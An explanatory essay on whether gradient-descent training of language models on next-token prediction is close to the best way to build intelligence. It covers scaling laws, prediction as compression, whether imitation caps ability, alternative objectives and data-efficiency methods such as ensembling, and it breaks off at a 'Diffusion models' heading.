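# Is gradient descent on language modelling close to the best way to build intelligence?

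## The current training recipe and what "near-optimal" means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. The leading general-purpose AI systems of 2026 are based on such networks, and developers build nearly all of them in the same way. They start with a transformer, a network design introduced by Google researchers in 2017. In pretraining, they train it to predict a huge body of text that people wrote or that programs derived from human writing. They use gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the network's numerical weights. Post-training then turns the resulting predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. Finally, the developers freeze the weights and put the model to use. "The recipe" below means this whole sequence.

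The recipe works in the sense that its models keep improving. But researchers disagree about whether it is close to the best way to build intelligence, partly because they mean different things by "best".

### From text to a trained model

Most companies keep their training details private, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) publishes the data, code and logs for six models. The numbers in this walk-through come mainly from the model with 32 billion parameters (weights).

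Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. This model has a fixed vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of 5,120 numbers, which then passes through 64 layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token, compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In "She found her keys and picked them up", this lets the vector at "them" take in information from "keys". The feed-forward step, which holds about four-fifths of this model's parameters, then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, one more multiplication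 gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

The right answer is the token that comes next in the text. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the probability was 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens, so lower is better. A model that gave every token in this vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 12.4.

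One step of gradient descent goes like this. The model makes its predictions on a batch of text, here 2,432 sequences of 8,192 tokens, about 20 million tokens in all. The training program then works backwards through the network and computes, for every weight w, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. That quantity is the gradient, ∂L/∂w, and each weight moves a little way against it:

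w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. In practice the K2 Team used AdamW, a variant that rescales each move using running averages of past gradients and also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They took 1.1 million steps and so went through about 22 trillion tokens. Then came a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with the same objective but a context window (the stretch of text the model can take in at once) that grew from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

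Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may produce three more, because lists of questions are common in text. Post-training changes this, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual order. The model is first fine-tuned on demonstrations, still by next-token prediction, but on text that consists of good answers. Preference tuning follows, often as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model is then trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. This learned judge is itself a model and can wrongly give high scores to padded or flattering answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses a learned judge only for open-ended quality, where no automatic check exists,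 and lowers the scores of overlong answers.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, for instance by running tests or comparing the final number with the known answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For their largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialists in roughly this way, including ones for search and scientific reasoning, merged their weights into one model, and finished with another round of demonstrations. After release the weights stay fixed, though the model can use new information that a user puts in the prompt (in-context learning).

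### The scaling law

Pretraining consumes most of the computation, so developers want to know in advance what a given budget will buy. The standard tool is a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

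N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many sentences could continue in several ways. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a bigger network means training on less text.

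The published constants, E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, were somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published plot and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error. The published constants implied that about 70 training tokens per parameter was best, whereas the original paper's other two methods gave about 20, and its team then built a model using about that ratio. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, which agrees with the figure of 20.

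Two DeepMind models of about equal training cost make a good worked example. Gopher was large and saw little text. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their prediction, was a quarter of the size and saw more than four times as much. With the refit constants:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
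| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^a | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| B/D^b | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

(The decimals are there so that the sums add up. They overstate the precision, since the standard error on E alone is 0.03.) Gopher's size adds less to its loss than Chinchilla's does, but its shortage of training text adds much more, so Chinchilla has the lower total loss.

### Four meanings of "optimal"

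Someone who calls the recipe near-optimal could mean that no other method reaches the same loss with less compute, or that none reaches it with less data. The claim could also be about ability rather than loss, or about what the method can reach at any scale. A method can be near-optimal in one of these senses and far from optimal in another.

The ratio often called "compute-optimal", twenty tokens per parameter, only settles how to divide a training budget between model size and text for one kind of network. It doesn't compare the transformer with other architectures, and it ignores the cost of running the model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train small models far beyond this ratio because they are cheaper to run. The K2 model above was trained on about 680 tokens per parameter, 34 times the rule of thumb, which is a poor use of training compute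 by the Chinchilla standard but still a reasonable choice.

Data gives a different optimum. By the refit formula, a network of Gopher's size could match Chinchilla's loss on about 540 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, at roughly 1.5 times the compute. So the most compute-efficient version of the recipe isn't the most data-efficient one, and a rival method could beat it on one measure while losing on the other. (The formula also covers only a single pass through the text. Hoffmann and colleagues did not study repetition.)

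Within one family of models, lower loss mostly means more ability. The predicted loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is under 0.03, yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. *K2-Horizon* reports a similar case. A sparse model that uses about a seventh as many parameters per token as the 32-billion-parameter model ended pretraining with a slightly higher loss and scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower on four benchmarks.

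The link between pretraining loss and capability is weaker across model families. Loss depends on the test text, and loss per token also depends on the tokeniser. The K2 Team chose its mix of training data by predicted benchmark scores rather than loss. Post-training also adds abilities that pretraining loss doesn't measure, so the best method for predicting text could still be a mediocre way to build a capable system. The gap between loss and capability probably matters more than it used to, since the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that capability gains increasingly come from post-training.

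The ceiling is the hardest of the four to assess. The fitted formula can't establish that the recipe approaches perfect prediction. As N and D grow without limit, the loss in the formula approaches E, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text. But if transformers had a permanent defect that added 0.05 to the loss at every scale, the fitting procedure would include that 0.05 in E. The estimate of E is also not very stable. It moved from 1.69 to 1.82 in the refit, which cut the estimated gap between Chinchilla's loss and E by more than a third, from about 0.25 to 0.16.

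The shape of the formula is also open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) compares a newer formula with Chinchilla's on the same set of training runs. In the basic comparison, the newer formula has about half the error inside the tested range (0.41 against 0.77), but nearly the same error on the farthest extrapolations (2.32 against 2.46), which are the ones that claims about limits depend on. Even if loss has a floor, that alone doesn't establish a limit on ability, which depends on what a perfect predictor of human text would have to know.

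### Constant-factor and exponent gains

How much a better training method would matter depends on whether its advantage grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses this advantage as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match what the old one does with C. If f is constant, the improvement is a constant-factor gain. If the new method's loss falls more steeply as compute increases, f grows with C, and the improvement is an exponent gain.

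A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose the old method's reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, a rival's falls as compute to the power −0.06, and the two start level. With a thousand times more compute, the old method's reducible loss shrinks by a factor of 1000^0.05, or about 1.41. The rival gets the same reduction with 1000^(5/6), or about 316, times more compute, so it saves a factor of 3.2. In general, the saving is the old method's increase in compute to the power 1/6. The table compares this with a method that halves the compute needed at every scale.

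| Scale-up from the level start | Saving, constant-factor gain | Saving, exponent gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 1,000× | 2× | 3.2× |
| 1,000,000× | 2× | 10× |

In a small experiment, the constant-factor gain looks like the better idea. A method with the steeper curve could even start out three times less efficient than the old method and catch up only after a 729-fold scale-up. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods look bad at small scale but would do better at large scale, where few people can afford to test them. Their measurements suggest that the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer was an exponent gain and that most later refinements were not.

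The compute saving depends on the ratio of the exponents, not their difference. Measured exponents for transformers are higher than in the example, ranging from about 0.09 in the runs of Gundlach and colleagues to about 0.15 in those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Raising the exponent from 0.15 to 0.16 would cut the compute needed by a factor of only 2.4 after a millionfold scale-up.

Larger improvements may be possible. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the exponents in their formula, a and b, are both below 1/2. They cite theory in which 1/2 is the best exponent that one-pass gradient methods can guarantee for data, and the expected exponent for model size in simple two-layer networks. They urge future work to raise both. When a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −ab/(a+b). That power is −0.18 with the refit constants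 and would be −0.25 if a and b were both 1/2. If a method with the better exponents started at the same reducible loss as the current one, it would need about a fiftieth of the compute to match the current method after a millionfold scale-up. Nobody has shown that such a method exists for text, and the theory is only a loose guide to networks as deep as language models.

Informed opinions differ widely on how close the current recipe is to the best possible. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might scale to general intelligence with some innovation, but he puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Others think the recipe is improving steadily. According to estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the compute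 needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues from the human brain that, even with such improvements, the recipe is far behind a method nobody has found yet.

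## What predicting human text can teach

Pretraining scores a model only on the probability it gives to the next token. Whether this objective limits the recipe depends on how much a model must learn to predict well. Information theory gives part of the answer, because predicting a text and compressing it into a small file are the same task.

### Prediction as compression

Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns any predictor into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the piece belonging to the actual token, divides that piece in the same way among the possible second tokens, and repeats this to the end of the text. If the first token had a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.25, the remaining interval is 0.125 wide, and it takes about three binary digits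 to specify a number inside it. Each token takes about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A receiver with the same model can replay the divisions and recover the text exactly.

So the length of the compressed file in bits is the model's total loss divided by ln 2, apart from a little rounding. The division is needed because the loss uses natural logarithms. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 is about 2.84 bits per token. Conversely, any compressor defines a predictor that gives a continuation a higher probability if it adds fewer bits to the file.

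In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used language models of the time to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla, which was trained on text, shrank the Wikipedia data to 8.3% of its size, the images to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0%. (These figures come from the results table; the abstract gives 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) PNG, an image format, shrank the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, shrank the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed, so it must have picked up the regularities of each 2,048-byte chunk from the chunk itself. A small transformer trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the images.

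These figures leave out the size of the model, which is also needed to unpack the text. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte of text being compressed. For a corpus the size of a training set, the weights add little. The 32-billion-parameter K2 model takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which adds about 0.02 bits per token when spread over its 22 trillion training tokens.

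### The ideal predictor

Compression also leads to a definition of the best possible predictor. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an idealised method, Solomonoff induction, which mixes the predictions of every program that could serve as a predictor. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each additional bit halves its weight. The mixture gives a text x the probability

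S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x)

where q(x) is the probability that program q gives to the text, and the sum runs over all programs. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives, for every q,

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The left side is the mixture's total loss in bits. It can exceed the loss of program q by at most ℓ(q) bits, however long the text is. If the shortest program that captures the process behind the data is a billion bits long, the mixture's loss over a trillion tokens averages at most a thousandth of a bit per token more than that program's.

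No computer can carry this out, because it would have to run every possible program, including ones that never finish, and no general procedure can identify those in advance. The bound also covers only data, not computation, since a program with short code gets a high weight even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Still, it shows that a predictor can keep improving on the prediction objective until it has captured the process that produced the data. For human text, that process includes the writers and the world they were writing about.

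### Does the task stop at human level?

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues, against a common assumption, that a model of human text need not be limited to the intelligence of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two large primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to choose the primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which no known method can do on today's computers if the primes are large enough.

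Yudkowsky also gave more ordinary examples. The numbers in a scientific paper's results section come from an experiment, so predicting them takes more than imitating how the author thinks. An author may have spent hours polishing a passage that the model has to predict with one pass through the network per token. The model also has to predict which mistakes people will make, though people make them without trying. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

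Those who replied accepted that the task has no human-level cap but disputed how much follows from this. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, compared it with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time takes no skill, and the difficulty of perfect play has no bearing on how good such a player is. Similarly, Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than doing a human's task as well as a human does.

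Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, rejected the comparison with humans altogether. He argued that brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would require understanding everything observable, including data from particle colliders. He thought the important question was how a learner uses its limited resources. Such a learner has little reason to work on strings that take a great deal of computation to predict, and it may fail even if it tries, as people do when they try to predict lottery numbers.

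A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defends a narrower reading, in which the objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. That seems right and is enough to defeat the argument for a cap, but it doesn't establish how far training will get. If no affordable model makes any progress on text like the list of primes, the loss on that text will be counted in the scaling law's constant term, E, even though a short but very slow program could predict it.

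Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what people would write, or *by* predicting it. One test is to have a model forecast how a news story ends, first directly and then by writing out a person's step-by-step reasoning. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought. He expected such copying to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically important work. If so, models might in practice keep using methods close to human ones for a long time, even if the training objective sets no upper limit on their ability.

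Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks that learning to predict human text can make a model more capable than the people who wrote it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he proposed asking a sufficiently good model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person has ever lived, a model that has learned how people's thoughts and ideas lead to their behaviour might be able to extrapolate to what one would do.

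This extrapolation is the weak point, because the training loss doesn't measure whether it is right. The corpus contains many words attributed to sages and geniuses, but people of ordinary ability made up most of them. A model that predicts such passages accurately will produce an ordinary writer's idea of wisdom. Labels based on real outcomes would work better. Tom Shlomi, replying to Yudkowsky, imagined chess records that give the winner before the moves, so that a user could ask for a game that White wins. He thought a good enough predictor would then play at a superhuman level. But a statement that White won is only weak evidence of brilliant play, since most winners in the data beat a weaker player.

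### Outplaying the players in the data

Chess also provides a measured example of models outperforming the people they learned from. For *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict human games from the website Lichess, character by character. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, a second on players up to 1,300 and a third on players up to 1,500. In 300 games each against the chess engine Stockfish, the first two models reached ratings of around 1,500, but the third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

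The improvement depends on temperature, which controls how a model chooses a move from its probabilities. At temperature 1, it plays each move with the probability it assigns to that move. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when every player is equally likely to have produced any given example, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best player, because its play is an average of theirs and an average can't exceed the maximum.

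Suppose each player finds the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random among 20 bad ones, so that each bad move has a probability of 3%. A model of these players finds the best move as often as they do at temperature 1, but every time at temperature 0. In effect, the temperature-0 model takes a vote among the players, and the best move wins because their errors are split among 20 moves. If the players instead all make the same tempting but bad capture the other 60% of the time, the low-temperature model makes that capture every time and plays the position worse than any of them.

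So averaging removes errors that people make independently but reinforces the ones they share. In the chess experiment, lowering the temperature of the 1,000-cap model raised its estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1,500 and 2,000 players. They also found that the moves in the 1,500-cap data were less varied. They say the effect isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

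A model can surpass its sources in other ways. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, on text about fictional people and places written by simulated experts. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right and made errors independently, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. For each fact, about 20 experts gave the same right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

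Real misconceptions are rarely so independent. A model can still do better than any single writer if people write more about subjects they understand, because the best-informed writers then produce most of the text on each topic. It might also put together what different people know. If one expert knows who somebody's teacher was and another knows where that teacher was born, a model can in principle combine the two facts to answer a question neither expert could. This comes closest to what Sutskever has in mind, but it depends on the network generalising well, which the loss alone doesn't guarantee.

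### The weight of a single token

Another criticism is that the objective mostly rewards models for learning things nobody cares about. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* again uses chess to argue this. The records of all human games fill several gigabytes, while Stockfish, which beats everyone, fits in three or four megabytes. To predict the records, a model has to learn how weak players go wrong and which openings were fashionable in the 1960s, as well as how to win.

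The training objective seems to put little weight on the key idea in a proof. Suppose a model has an average loss of 1.7 per token on a proof of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 1,700. One token carries the key idea, and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. Raising that probability to 0.9 lowers the total loss by ln 9, or about 2.2, which is 0.13% of the total. The model could get the same reduction by raising the probability of every token in the proof by a factor of 1.0022, without understanding the key idea any better.

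But a small change in loss can come with a large change in ability. If the proof has ten such tokens, the same improvement on all of them lowers the loss by 1.3% but raises the chance of getting all ten right from one in ten billion to 35%. The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla were about that close, though their exam scores clearly differed.

Gradient descent concentrates on the tokens a model predicts badly. The gradient on the correct token's score, before the softmax, is proportional in size to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token given a probability of 0.1 therefore gets ninety times the gradient of one given 0.99. The badly predicted tokens include key steps in proofs, but unfortunately also arbitrary surnames and phone numbers.

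*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* goes further and concludes that training of this kind can never lead to superintelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. But that theorem is about the average over all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern, and human text is nothing like a random sample of those. The complaint is stronger as a claim about efficiency, since a learner that could tell which tokens mattered should need less data or a smaller network. Ward A, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, agreed that the loss treats all text alike, but argued that if GPT-4 rivalled people at the few things they care about while training on everything else too, then human tests understate how much it had learned.

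### Changing the objective

The best-known attempt to improve the objective is multi-token prediction. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) gave a transformer several output heads on top of a shared body. At each position, one head predicts the next token, another predicts the one after that, and so on. The training loss is the sum of the heads' losses. After training, one can discard the extra heads and use the model as an ordinary next-token predictor.

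Predicting several tokens ahead changes how much each token counts in the loss. Suppose one choice in a text is hard to predict and everything after it follows easily. A model looking several tokens ahead will miss both the choice and the tokens that follow from it, so the choice affects more terms of the loss. Gloeckle and colleagues calculate that such a choice gets a weight of n(n+1)/2 when the model predicts n tokens ahead, while an inconsequential token gets n. With four tokens the ratio is 10 to 4. In the proof example, that would raise the key token's share from 0.13% to roughly 0.3%, which is a modest correction.

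On code, with the number of parameters held equal, the method hurt small models and helped large ones. A 13-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 17% more problems on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and 12% more on HumanEval, a similar test. But the advantage shrank with more training. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, four-token prediction raised the first-attempt score on MBPP from 30.0% to 33.8%. After a trillion tokens, in four passes over the data, it raised the score from 40.7% to 43.1%, and the lead on HumanEval had disappeared.

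Predicting two tokens made no difference on six standard benchmarks of ordinary language, and predicting four slightly lowered scores, though summaries improved. On school mathematics problems, the two-token model was ahead after 200 billion tokens and behind after 500 billion. An advantage that grows with model size might suggest a better scaling exponent, but fading with more data suggests the opposite. We can't tell from these benchmark scores which effect is larger at the frontier.

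The clearest benefit is speed. The extra heads can draft several tokens at once for the main head to check, which made generation about three times faster. But models already learn some of what this requires from ordinary next-token training. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) observes that standard next-token models contain a lot of information about later tokens, and uses light additional training to draw it out. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) generates several tokens at a time without changing the model's weights.

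Researchers have since tried many other training targets. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists a chained version of multi-token prediction, used in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and methods that predict the order of upcoming tokens, a concept spanning several tokens, or a compressed summary of what follows. It reports that such additions substantially reduce the amount of training data needed. All of them supplement next-token prediction, whereas the JEPA family of designs replaces it with prediction in an abstract space.

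### Predictors and agents

A perfect predictor of text would still not be the best possible agent. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an agent as an AI with a built-in goal that it pursues without further human intervention. Given the opening moves of a chess game between two beginners, the best predictor outputs a beginner's blunder where the best chess agent would play the strongest move. The predictor may well be able to find that move too, but someone has to prompt it in the right way.

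Knowing what usually follows an action can also differ from knowing what the action causes. In hospital records, patients on the strongest drugs may die more often because doctors give those drugs to the sickest people. A model given only the prescription would correctly predict a higher risk of death. A doctor who mistook that prediction for the drug's effect would withhold a treatment that works.

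A model trained by prediction may still be able to reason or plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the training objective to evolution, which shaped human brains for reproduction, though people don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. Predicting what a planner writes may require some ability to plan.

The formal difference between predicting and choosing actions is easiest to see in AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression*. AIXI uses a Solomonoff-style mixture to predict the results of every possible course of action, then takes the course with the highest expected reward. Even with an ideal predictor, Hutter had to add the reward and the search over actions. Developers now add something similar to language models with reinforcement learning in post-training.

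## How much data the recipe needs

What a model learns depends on its training objective and on how much it gets out of each page. The second factor matters more as text becomes scarce relative to computation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. Small-scale experiments show that models trained in the usual way miss much of what a text could teach them. How much frontier models miss is unknown.

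### Repeating the text

The simplest way to get more from a fixed body of text is to go through it again. Each pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula for how much repeated text is worth. If a model sees U unique tokens once and then R more times, the effective amount of data is

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

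where the fitted constant R* is about 15. Four epochs (R = 3) are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and sixteen are worth 10.5. No amount of repetition takes the total above 16. For a model with 8.7 billion parameters, four epochs on 44 billion tokens gave a loss only 0.5% higher than one pass over 178 billion.

Extra epochs can do harm in practice, although they never do in this formula. After enough of them the model overfits, meaning that its loss on new text (the validation loss) starts to rise while its loss on the training text keeps falling. On the first pass every passage is new, so a change that lowers the loss there will tend to lower it on other text too. On later passes the model can also lower the loss by using details that identify the passage. For example, if one document mentions a committee with an odd name that met on a Tuesday, the model can eventually predict "Tuesday" from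 the name alone. This doesn't help with other documents, and the weight changes that store the fact disturb other predictions. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a toy version in which each sequence has a part unique to it and a part with general patterns. It proves that ordinary training on repeated data can minimise the training loss by relying almost entirely on the unique part.

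Bigger networks have more room for such details. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training on repeated text with training on the same amount of fresh text. The extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on the number of epochs after the first divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. With four epochs and 20 unique tokens per parameter, this ratio is 0.15, and their formula gives an extra loss of about 0.003 bits per byte of text. With sixteen epochs and one unique token per parameter, the ratio is 15 and the extra loss is about 0.37 bits per byte. When they held the unique text fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended up worse than a single pass over the same text.

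Chai and Xiong used one training setup throughout, so these are limits of that setup. A different setup can extend them considerably.

### Using more computation instead of more text

Kim and colleagues took 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation. Under standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs tuned for each. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. AdamW already uses weight decay to shrink the weights slightly, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it up. General patterns provide that push in batch after batch, whereas a detail of one passage provides it only when the passage is repeated. For the largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual setting, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew.

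They then trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of the data, and averaged their outputs. Together, three such models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

| Method, on 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data saving at that loss | Data saving, best model trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
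| Standard settings | 3.75 (measured) | – | – |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 (extrapolated) | 2.29× | 2.09× |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 (extrapolated) | 5.17× | 3.75× |

A saving of 5.17× means the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss. That figure is an estimate for an infinite number of infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and saved 3.75×, which is the safer number to quote.

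### Why an ensemble has a lower loss

Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at one position in a text and 0.1 at another, and a second model does the reverse. Each has an average loss of (0.69 + 2.30)/2, or 1.50. If we average their probabilities, the correct token gets 0.3 at both positions, and the average loss falls to 1.20. Going from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the loss at a position by 1.10, while going from 0.5 to 0.3 raises it by only 0.51, because the logarithm penalises very low probabilities heavily.

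The example generalises. Because the curve −ln p bends upwards, the loss of the averaged probability can never exceed the average of the models' losses. Kim and colleagues instead averaged the scores that go into the softmax, which gives the same guarantee. But the gain is zero if all the models make identical predictions, so an ensemble needs models that are each good but make different mistakes.

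Models trained on the same text can make different predictions for at least two reasons. Their overfitting depends partly on the starting weights and the order of the data, so averaging their predictions cancels some of it. They may also learn different things that are all true. For example, a page might be recognisable as a recipe from its layout or from its vocabulary. A model that has learned one of these clues already predicts most such pages well and gains little from learning the other. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a single model tends to learn only one clue, and that separately trained models happen to learn different ones. They also found that large ensembles work best when each member trains for more epochs and with less weight decay than would be best for a single model. That fits both explanations, since overfitted members are worse individually but disagree more.

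Running eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one, so Kim and colleagues tried to compress the ensemble into a single model by distillation. They had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text together, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original data. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the new model's was 3.36, and the best that ordinary training had achieved at this size was 3.57. The new model therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's gain over ordinary training. Even distilling a single model into a new one of the same size produced a better model than the one it was distilled from.

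I think this is the paper's most informative result on whether gradient descent is close to optimal. A network of 300 million parameters could represent a much better predictor, and the 200 million tokens contained enough information to find it, but ordinary gradient descent on those tokens didn't find it.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The loss fell with more data at almost the same rate for all three methods, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, which suggests that the gain is a constant factor at any dataset size. But that's a long extrapolation from four dataset sizes, since the K2 model described earlier trained on nearly 14,000 times as much text as the largest of them.

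They also used the approach to train an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while an ordinary run over 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. About half of the ensemble's improvement over an ordinary run on 4 billion tokens came from using smaller batches and repeating the data, before any ensembling.

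### Slowrun

The largest claimed reduction in data comes from Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest to reach the lowest validation loss with 100 million tokens of web text and almost no limit on computation. In March 2026 an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each matched the loss that a standard model reached with a billion tokens. According to the contest's code repository (Q Labs, 2026), the ensemble's run took about 44 hours on 16 H100 chips. That is nearly 9,000 times the computation of one pass by the standard model.

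Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) have since raised the saving to 12.9× in *q0*. They present ensembling as a rough approximation to Solomonoff's mixture of all programs, and look for a way to collect ensemble members with less training. Their program repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate within one run and saves a copy of the model at each low point. Each copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it, and a final step works out how much weight each copy should get. With 56 epochs in total, this matched an ordinary ensemble that used 256.

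The size of these savings depends heavily on the baseline. Slowrun measures them against nanochat, a small open-source training program, whose loss is 4.73 with 100 million tokens, 3.37 with 400 million and 3.05 with a billion. Mandal and colleagues report that, without an ensemble, their network reaches a loss of 3.80 after one ordinary pass over the 100 million tokens, a 2.3× saving on the nanochat scale, and 3.365 after four ordinary passes, a 4× saving. So a better network and a few repeats account for a factor of 4 in the first 10× saving, and ensembling and very long training account for the remaining factor of about 2.5. Kim and colleagues used a baseline that already repeated its data and had a tuned model size, so their 5.17× isn't comparable with Slowrun's 10×.

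Q Labs calls the behaviour at larger scale an open question. Techniques that stop an oversized network from overfitting may do less for a network that is small relative to its training data. A Slowrun model has 18 parameters per token of text, while the K2 model had 680 tokens per parameter. No developer can use thousands of times the computation of a frontier run either, though a version that needs less computation and reduces the data required by a factor of two or three might well be worth having once new text runs short.

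### Diffusion models

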